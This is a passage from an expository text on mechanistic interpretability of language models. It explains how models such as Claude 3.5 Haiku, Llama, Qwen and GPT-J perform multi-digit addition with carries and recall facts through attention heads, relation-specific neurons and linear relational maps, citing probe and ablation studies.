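Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for operands ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down but the size path was largely unaffected, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit. When they suppressed the features for operands ending in 9 instead, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 1 in the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Suppressing the rough sizes left the last-digit path intact.

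The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995 because the first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed later features that produce 27.

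This reuse suggests that the model has something more general than a memory of sums in the form "36 + 59 =". It still has to find the two numbers in the text and recognise that it should add them, and the graphs don't fully explain how it does this.

Claude's own explanation doesn't match the graph. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But another graph, made for the question that produced the 95, contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. Claude presumably learned to write such explanations from people's descriptions of addition, separately from learning to add, so its account is poor evidence of how it calculates.

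### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

An attribution graph covers only the features active on its prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't establish that the model handles 21 + 17 the same way, let alone 226 − 68. The researchers partly addressed this by recording feature activity on all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. Most connections between these features followed the same pattern, from operands to pairs of operands to properties of the sum. This is evidence that the model uses a general method for small additions, though a connection between two features doesn't prove that the model uses it on every sum where both are active.

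The graph describes a transcoder that stands in for the model's MLPs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22%, so the model's actual calculation may be messier than the graph suggests, as with GPT-2's transcoder. The researchers sorted the features into groups by hand. The graph also treats the heads' attention as fixed, so it can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position.

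### Why carries make some sums harder

The sums 147 + 251 = 398 and 147 + 255 = 402 differ only in the last digit of one operand, but every digit of the answer changes. In the second sum, 7 + 5 = 12 sends a 1 to the tens column. The tens digits add up to 9, so the extra 1 makes 10 and sends another 1 to the hundreds. If $t_i$ is the sum of the operands' digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the incoming carry, then the output digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

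$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Counting columns from the right, $c_0 = 0$.

When people add on paper, they start on the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A model that writes one digit per token starts on the left, so it has to write the 4 of 402 before the 2. To get the first digit right, it must already account for the carries from all the later columns.

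Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one column ahead. They studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which use one token per digit, and Llama3-8B, which uses up to three digits per token. They first trained linear probes to read the digits of a three-digit result from the residual stream just before the model answers. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes read the first digit well and the second less well. Accuracy on the last digit stayed below 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

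Under the researchers' proposed rule, the model adds up the next column to check whether it will produce a carry. With two operands, this fails only if the next column adds up to 9, because the answer then depends on the column after that. For 147 + 293, the tens make 13, so there will be a carry whatever the units are. For 147 + 255, the tens make 9, so the rule can only give a guess. The researchers tested this by measuring how often the model got the first digit right on 100 sums of each kind.

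| Case | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens make 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens make 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

The one-digit models do poorly on exactly the sums the rule predicts. A carry alone doesn't make a sum hard, since 252 + 163 has one and is easy. The sum 256 + 142 is hard even though it has no carry.

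But the models do better than the rule in the hard cases. If they ignored the units, they would average 50% over the last two rows, even if they guessed one answer more often than the other. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so they must have some information about the units.

Baeumel and colleagues also report that the rule's predicted accuracy on the first digit, 97.4%, almost matches what the models achieve on ordinary additions. That prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the prediction should be about 95%. Gemma's accuracy is higher, at 97.1%, which again suggests that Gemma uses more than one column.

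More operands make the problem worse because carries can be larger. With four operands, a carry can be as high as 3, and the rule leaves it uncertain whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The units add up to 21, which brings the tens to 30, so the right carry is 3 and the answer is 901. The next table compares the published predictions for the first digit with the results for prompts without a worked example.

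| Operands | Predicted | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

With many operands, limited lookahead explains only part of the failure. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models rarely see such long sums in training. They didn't test whether larger models look further ahead.

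### A carry as a noisy quantity

A model could also estimate the carry using all the later columns at once. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose this for Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave the model 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so that earlier mistakes couldn't cause later ones.

The researchers distinguish the column sum, the incoming carry and the output digit. At the fifth digit of the answer, lightweight probes on the final layer could read the model's output digit with 98.8% accuracy, the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% and the true incoming carry with 96.8%. Most errors seem to come from the carry. The model was off by one in 657 of the 705 classified errors (93%), as it would be if it added the column correctly but used a carry that was 1 too high or too low.

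The researchers define a "carry potential" $\Phi$, which is the sum of everything to the right, measured in units of the current column. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so

$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51$$

Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. In their model of the errors, the network has only a noisy estimate of $\Phi$. A small error does no harm at 1.51 but can change the carry if $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

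$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The observed error rate has this shape, with peaks near whole numbers and very few errors halfway between them. The best fit for three operands was $\sigma \approx 0.05$, rising to 0.12 for four operands and 0.25 for five. Putting these values into the formula gives the following error rates:

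| Carry potential | 3 operands | 4 operands | 5 operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 42% | 47% | 48% |
| 1.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 1.10 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.50 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% |

This account would also explain why columns that add up to 9 are hard but not impossible for the model. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is 0.98 in 147 + 251 and 1.02 in 147 + 255, just below and just above the threshold. The model has some information about the units, but the difference between the two values is small compared with the noise.

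The two accounts lead to different predictions for 149 + 349. The tens add up to 8, so looking one column ahead is enough to rule out a carry to the hundreds. But the units add up to 18, which brings the carry potential to 0.98, so a noisy estimate should often get the carry wrong. Sums like this would be a good test, though Wen and colleagues fitted their noise levels only to sums with three or more operands.

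Wen and colleagues tested the role of the carry by recalculating Qwen's digits from the probes' readings. Qwen's own answers had 86.3% of digits right. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96.0%, while combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave only 90.5%, so the information about the carry is the weaker of the two. The researchers also pushed activations along the direction between two neighbouring carry states. In four examples, a smaller push was enough to change the output digit when the carry potential was close to a whole number.

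They found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but they didn't trace which heads and neurons produce the estimate. One would also expect any approximate method, including Claude's rough-size path, to make errors near whole numbers. The error pattern is therefore good evidence that the model estimates the carry imprecisely, but it doesn't show which mechanism produces the estimate.

*Modular Arithmetic* provides some evidence that carries are separate from the digit circuits, at least in Llama3-8B. The researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons also contained the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the last digit changed without a carry to the tens. Similarly, swapping the tens neurons changed the tens digit without a carry to the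 hundreds.

### One digit or three per token

Tokenisation determines how much of the answer a model must compute at once. To write 402 as one token, Llama3-8B must have computed all three digits by its final layer. Baeumel and colleagues' probes could read all three there, and the model handled sums whose tens digits add up to 9 without difficulty. Neurons for units, tens and hundreds can all contribute to the same token, and a neuron for results from 150 to 180 can directly raise the logits of matching numbers. A model with one token per digit has no token for 158, so such a neuron could only raise the logit of the next digit.

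Gemma 2 9B, which uses one-digit tokens, has a different arrangement of neurons. Just before it writes the first digit of a three-digit answer, 70% to 90% of the neurons in each late layer respond to the hundreds column. A large group also responds to the tens column in layers 28 to 31, but this group is smaller in later layers. *Modular Arithmetic* reports no units neurons at this point. The tens neurons may help predict a carry, which would fit a model that mainly uses the next column to predict carries.

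With longer tokens, carries can still be hard, but the difficulty depends on where the token boundary falls as well as on the digits. Llama3-8B splits 111,382 into 111 and 382, and writes a six-digit answer as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token is 223 only because 382 + 634 exceeds 1,000. The hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add up to 9, so the carry depends on the tens. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply for sums of this kind, but it was perfect when a carry of the same form happened inside a single token.

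A model that writes out the steps of an addition does not need to look ahead for carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines models that add from right to left in words. Each line gives a column's digits, the incoming carry and the result, so the carry is already in the text when the model needs it. The researchers changed the incoming carry and kept the rest of the calculation fixed, which makes it possible to study how the model uses the carry.

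The format of the answer can also lead a model to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, using answers with a space before each digit. The space gives the model an extra position to prepare the digit, and the incoming carry can be read from its activations there. The researchers suggest that large pretrained models lack such a systematic carry because their training data didn't require them to learn one.

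## Heads and neurons that serve particular relations

To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model needs a stored fact with three parts: a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (being in a country) and an object (Italy). A model could use different mechanisms to recall facts for different relations, such as one set of heads for countries and another for chief executives. The mechanism could also vary between subjects within one relation, such as two athletes whose sport the model has to name, or between models that store the same fact.

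### The staged account

The first detailed account left little room for any of this. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements with a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's initial vectors, which usually spoils the answer.
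3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the saved activations, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

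Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and divided the process into three stages:

1. Early MLPs enrich the subject by adding many of its attributes to the residual stream at its last token. For Iron Man, the logit lens shows Marvel, Stark and armor.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt.
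3. Attention heads at the last position extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject.

For the first stage, they looked at the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest at the subject's last position. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the outputs of early MLPs in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

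To establish the order of the other two stages, they stopped the last position from attending to certain words for a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation's words did its greatest damage in earlier layers than blocking the subject did. For the third stage, they checked whether the answer was the top token in the output of any attention layer. It was for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, so even in the model that the account describes, attention usually extracts the answer but MLPs sometimes do it instead.

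Later research has confirmed the order but revised other parts of the account. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested it in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, Agarwal gave the model a prompt about the capital of France and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt about the language of Japan. The model should answer "French" if the replacement carries only the relation, and "Japanese" if it carries the answer itself. When the replacement was made in the middle layers, the model mostly applied the new relation to the original subject. When it was made in late layers, the model mostly gave the other prompt's answer.

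In Llama-3-8B, the relation began to control the answer at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20. This gap falls to six layers under a stricter threshold for "control", but the relation came first in all four models at every threshold tested. Information about the subject was already present in early layers, where replacing the residual stream at the subject's own position changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time. The delay is therefore in moving that information to the last position. Five of the eight kinds of prompt ask for word forms or opposites rather than facts about the world, so this is better evidence for a general order of processing than for a mechanism specific to facts.

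### Separating what a head reads

In the staged account, the relation determines what the heads extract. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that some heads also attend to the relation's words and raise the logits of a whole category of answers, whatever the subject is. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts about 10 relations.

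Their method extends direct logit attribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its direct contribution to a logit is too, and researchers can add up the parts that come from any group of tokens $G$:

$$D_G = \sum_{j \in G} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\, w_o$$

Here $i$ is the last position, and $w_o$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for the right answer. As before, the equation leaves out rescaling. Chughtai and colleagues calculated $D$ separately for the subject's tokens and for the relation's words, then averaged each over all prompts with the same relation. The ratio between the two averages determines the type of head:

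| Type | Definition |
|---|---|
| Subject head | The subject's tokens contribute more than 10 times as much as the relation's words |
| Relation head | The relation's words contribute more than 10 times as much as the subject's tokens |
| Mixed head | Neither ratio exceeds 10 |

The researchers admit that the cut-off of 10 is somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy. They also label each head separately for each relation, so a "relation head" for sports may not be one for capital cities.

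MLPs at the last position make a fourth contribution. Like relation heads, they raise the logits of many answers of the requested kind without favouring the right one, and their output hardly depends on the subject. Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the logit.

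### Why the answer is Italy

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise attributes of the Colosseum and others raise names of countries. Italy belongs to both groups. The ranks of the logits in Pythia-2.8b show the effect of each group, where 1 is the model's top prediction:

| Token | Attribute of the Colosseum | Country | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Albania | No | Yes | 2 |
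| Rome | Yes | No | 3 |
| Egypt | No | Yes | 14 |
| Greece | No | Yes | 16 |
| ancient | Yes | No | 34 |
| ruins | Yes | No | 98 |

Rome's third place makes sense if some heads retrieve facts about the Colosseum regardless of the question, but there is no obvious reason for it if the model only looked up the country. For example, head 2 in layer 17 is a subject head for this relation, and it raises the scores of Italy, Rome and Roman when it attends to the Colosseum.

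A mixed head reads both the subject and the relation. When the subject is the Colosseum, head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.96 to the logit of Italy by reading the subject's tokens and another 0.30 by reading the relation's words. The relation's words raise Italy more than other countries, and Chughtai and colleagues think this is because earlier heads have already copied information about the subject to those positions. But when the subject is the Taj Mahal, the relation's words add 0.25 to the logit of India and 0.22 to that of Pakistan, so they barely distinguish the right country from its neighbour.

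Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit could add 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, and another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3. If the logit of "false" is fixed at 1.5, "true" has the higher logit only when both conditions hold. Heuristic neurons combine in the same way in arithmetic, where several broad rules together narrow the answer to one number.

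### Shared heads and misfires

Some heads serve several relations. For example, head 31 in layer 13 is an important relation head for both sports and countries. Other heads respond to a category that doesn't quite match the relation. The strongest relation head for "plays the sport of" promotes soccer and tennis but also violin, ballet and "role", apparently because people can play or perform all of these.

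Even within a single relation, the model can use different subject heads for different subjects. Head 9 in layer 21 raises the score for basketball when the subject is Michael Jordan, soccer for David Beckham and tennis for Roger Federer. Head 17 in layer 22 raises the score for basketball but no other sport, and it attends less to athletes who don't play basketball. It can therefore help the model name Jordan's sport but helps little with Beckham's.

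The basketball head attends strongly to Jordan whatever the prompt is about. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", subject heads still raise the irrelevant answer "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this a misfire. It usually does no harm, because relation heads don't raise "basketball", which isn't a country, while both kinds of head raise "USA".

This suggests that the relation has less influence on attention than in the staged account. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few subject heads whose attention changed with the relation in an understandable way, and all of them dealt with countries. But *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) presents evidence that the relation does influence attention, at least in prompts that specify a time. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and the heads most sensitive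 to the relation helped produce the right answer. A relation can apparently affect recall both by making a category of answers more likely and by selecting which heads read from the subject.

How much each type of component contributes also depends on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed each type's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss increased. The loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Because they removed only the direct contribution, later components couldn't compensate for it.

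| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark is in a country | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Person is from a country | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |
| Person plays a sport | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Company makes a product | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Food has a main nutrient | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Relation heads matter most for products and hardly at all for nutrients. Even the two relations whose answers are countries have different profiles. Each row uses only 7 to 15 prompts, and the percentages depend on how low the initial loss was, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows. But the ranking of the components changes so much between relations that the variation is probably real.

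### Neurons for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that serve particular relations. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 on 12 relations, with prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They counted every output of the three matrices in an MLP as a neuron. This definition is broader than the one used so far and gives 835,584 neurons in the smaller model.

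To find the neurons for a relation, they took prompts about it that the model answered correctly and added four times as many prompts about other relations. For each neuron, they ranked all the prompts by its average activation and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every prompt about the relation comes before all the others and around 0.2 for an unrelated neuron. They kept the 3,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 0.4% of the total in the smaller model.

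They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 other facts for each relation, all about new subjects. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the neurons must do more than recall facts about particular subjects, although some may help produce answers that recur across subjects, such as the names of continents.

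The neurons might still respond only to the wording of the prompts, since the prompts for a relation follow a template. Liu and colleagues found the neurons with English prompts, but removing them also lowered accuracy on German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese translations for most relations, which makes this less likely.

Relations vary widely in how many neurons they depend on. Removing 50 neurons from the smaller model reduced its accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. With 50,000 neurons removed, it still got about 20% of people's occupations right. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with fewer possible answers rely on fewer neurons.

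Facts within a relation differ too. Removing 3,000 neurons seldom brought accuracy to zero, so some facts usually survived. To see whether each lost fact depended on its own few neurons, the researchers looked at the 103 facts that the smaller model could recall without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000, the model lost just 25 of these facts. Most of the 103 were therefore lost only when both groups of neurons were removed, much as the model can still do many sums without one of its heuristics.

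For 9 of 12 relations in the smaller model and 9 of 11 in the larger one, the surviving facts were more common in a large public collection of text, which Liu and colleagues used in place of Llama-2's unpublished training data. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model. It may arise simply because the model is more confident about common facts, so it takes a larger disruption to change its answer. In that case, common and rare facts could use the same mechanism.

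### What removing them does to other relations

The sets of neurons overlap much more than chance would predict. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would share about 11. The sets for people's occupations and athletes' positions share 297, and those for mothers and fathers share 2,053. The mother and father prompts have many subjects in common, which may explain part of the overlap between those two sets.

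But overlap doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a set of neurons. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position in both models, but the reverse wasn't true. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model needs to identify the sport before it can name the position. Removing the neurons for constellations also made both models worse at naming the continent of a landmark, perhaps because both relations involve location.

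Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improves accuracy on another relation. Both models became slightly better at naming company headquarters without the neurons for chief executives. Each relation had only 50 test facts, so one fact changes accuracy by two percentage points, and small gains like this may be due to chance.

Removing the neurons for the landmark-to-country relation made the smaller model better at naming a landmark's continent but made the larger model worse at it. Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the two sizes in how removing one relation's neurons affected other relations, although both models learned from the same data. Other models therefore seem more likely to have relation-specific neurons than to share them between the same relations.

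### Relations that concentrate in a few heads

The number of possible answers may also affect how widely a relation's features spread across attention heads. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of 16 relations a sentence expresses. The probes read the output of each head just before the model writes the object. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of the probe's guesses for a relation that were right, and the number of possible answers comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

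| Relation | Possible answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 99% |
| Voice type | 96 | 94% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76% |
| Crosses (a river, for example) | 15,572 | 88% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 44% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 40% |
| Follows | 1,706,612 | 66% |

The probe generally identifies relations with fewer possible answers more easily, though "follows" is a clear exception. Popovič and Färber also counted how many heads supply 95% of the probe's signal for each relation, and found fewer for the relations that the probe identifies well. They conclude that a narrow range of answers predicts both high precision and a signal concentrated in a few heads.

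Together with the finding that a few neurons matter a lot for constellations, this makes it plausible that models handle narrow relations with fewer parts. But the concentration is a property of the trained probe, and a probe can leave out heads that the model uses. Popovič and Färber did not test for this by removing heads.

The comparison has other confounds. Sentences about the relations with few answers tend to use similar words, although the researchers found that only 5% to 8% of the probes' errors were consistent with a strong reliance on such words. Relations with many answers also tend to connect entities that are related in other ways. If Ann is Ben's mother, for example, Ben is Ann's child. The probes had to distinguish "mother", "child" and "spouse", which is harder than distinguishing a constellation from a voice type. Sixteen relations are too few to show how much of the pattern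 comes from the range of answers itself.

### The same fact in different models

Chughtai and colleagues found the three types of head in other models, but the types don't always behave the same way. In Pythia-6.9B, relation heads often favour the right answer. One raises the score of "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham while attending only to the relation's words. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the player's name, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. The larger model apparently copies facts about the player to the word "sport" first, so the relation head's output depends on the player as well as the relation.

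Families of models may also differ in how they enrich the subject. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token usually had the largest effect. In Alibaba's Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, often larger than that of restoring MLP outputs. The DeepSeek models in the comparison are Qwen or LLaMA models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and they mostly resembled the models they came from.

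A second experiment seems to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's residual stream but kept one attention or MLP layer in its noisy state. For each model, they chose the attention layer and the MLP layer where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed.

| Model | Attention layer | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
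| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs are crucial in every model, and early attention matters least in the Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention because information can bypass a single blocked layer. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention this way greatly reduced this count in the Qwen-based models. There were exceptions, since LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

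Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. The experiments show that these layers matter, but they might combine the information that the MLPs need to look up a fact, rather than store the fact themselves. That would explain why restoring attention helps so much and why the recovery still depends on the MLPs. Qwen-2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern for single-token subjects, so the attention layers do more than join the pieces of a long name. The researchers also compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary, but none of these alone explained the difference between model families.

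The order of the later stages seems more stable than the location of enrichment. The relation also took control before the subject in Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models Agarwal studied.

LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, departs further. It fills in masked tokens, and each position can attend to words on both sides. An ordinary model processes "The Colosseum" before the words that specify the relation, so it has to enrich the subject without information about which fact is needed. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA's first attention layer mixes the relation's wording into the subject's residual stream before the early MLPs process it. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to the relation's words in that layer preserved 84% of the layer's effect on recall. LLaDA's early MLPs can therefore process the Colosseum differently depending on whether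 the prompt is about its country or its age.

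## Linear maps from subject to answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to describe what the heads and neurons that recall a fact compute together. For the relation "plays the instrument", for example, they asked whether a single matrix and a fixed offset could turn a model's vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the vector from which it predicts "trumpet". If so, everything the later layers do for that relation would amount to one simple operation. They call this approximation a linear relational embedding (LRE). It works very well for some relations and hardly at all for others.

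### An idea from family trees

The name comes from *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000), which represents concepts as vectors and relations as matrices. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix should give a vector close to the answer's. The paper's simplest example puts the numbers 0 to 9 around a circle, much as the Clock algorithm does. The relation "plus 3" is a rotation by 108°, which takes 4, at 144°, to 7, at 252°. A system trained on 70 of the 90 facts of this kind got all 90 right. Another was trained on how 24 people in two family trees are related and correctly completed 12 facts left out of its training.

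Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices together so that multiplying them would give the right answers. Language models are not trained to do this. Hernandez and colleagues took the vectors from a trained language model and looked for a matrix that describes what the model already does with them.

### Deriving the map

Let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token after some layer $\ell$. Let $o$ be the final residual stream at the last position of the prompt, which the model converts into logits. The computation from $s$ to $o$ is a function, $o = F(s)$. $F$ also depends on the wording of the prompt, but this stays the same for all subjects of one relation.

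$F$ is complicated, but close to any one subject $s_0$ it is nearly straight, as a short piece of a curve is:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big[F(s_0) - Js_0\big]$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_0$. Each entry is the rate at which one number in $o$ changes as one number in $s$ changes. The right-hand side is an affine map, meaning a matrix times $s$ plus a fixed offset.

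If the model handles a relation in a nearly linear way, the Jacobian should be much the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged the matrix and the offset over eight example subjects:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

The prompt for each example also contained the other seven facts, which makes it clear to the model what kind of answer should follow. Finally, they multiplied the matrix by a constant $\beta$:

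$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The constant is necessary because $W$ underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. When the researchers measured the change along the straight line between two subjects, it was about 2.5 times as large as $W$ predicted for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for capital cities. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a component uses it. Making $s$ longer therefore doesn't make $o$ longer, and the Jacobian may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong.

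Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the size matters. Part of the prediction is the same for every subject, and if the part that depends on the subject is too weak, the map gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose the shared part favours Paris over Rome by 4 points, while the part specific to Italy favours Rome by 3. The map would wrongly answer Paris for Italy. With $\beta = 2.25$, Italy's part grows to 6.75 and Rome wins. (Rohweder and colleagues also scale the Jacobian inside the offset, so that $\beta$ magnifies only the difference between a subject and the examples.)

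Hernandez and colleagues used $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation in GPT-J. This raised the map's average agreement with the model from 43%, with $\beta = 1$, to 59%. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but it still agreed with the model 17% of the time.

### A relation that fits and one that doesn't

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the method can fail. Four countries have the states $(x, y)$ in the table, and the model answers two questions about each. For the hemisphere, it computes $2y + 0.5xy$ and answers "north" if the result is positive and "south" if negative. For the side of the road people drive on, it computes $2xy$ and answers "left" if the result is positive and "right" if negative. The map columns come from averaging over all four countries, with $\beta = 1$.

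| Country | State | Hemisphere, model | Hemisphere, map | Driving side, model | Driving side, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1) | −2.5 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| D | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The hemisphere function is slightly curved, so the map's numbers are slightly inaccurate, but it always gives the right answer. For the driving side, the slopes are $2y$ and $2x$. They have opposite signs for opposite countries and average to zero, so the map gives every country the same output. A larger $\beta$ doesn't help because it multiplies an average slope of zero.

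Using just one example doesn't solve the problem either. The approximation around country A is $2x + 2y - 2$, which is exactly right for A, B and C but gives −6 for D, where the model outputs 2. No affine map can get all four right. The states of A and D add up to the same vector as those of B and C, so an affine map's outputs for A and D must have the same total as its outputs for B and C. The model's outputs total 4 for A and D but −4 for B and C.

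### Two tests of the map

LRE faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top token:

$$\text{LRE faithfulness} = \text{share of subjects with } \operatorname{top}\big(\text{LRE}(s)\,W_U\big) = \operatorname{top}\big(F(s)\,W_U\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Unlike circuit faithfulness, this measure doesn't involve removing any part of the model. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, use "faithfulness" to mean how often the map gives the true answer. The two definitions give the same result in the original experiments, which include only facts that the model gets right.

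A map could agree with the model without describing anything the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran the map backwards to see whether it could change the model's answer. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they did the following:

1. Run the model on Miles Davis and on Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and save the final vectors $o$ and $o'$.
2. Calculate the change to the subject that should turn one into the other, $\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$.
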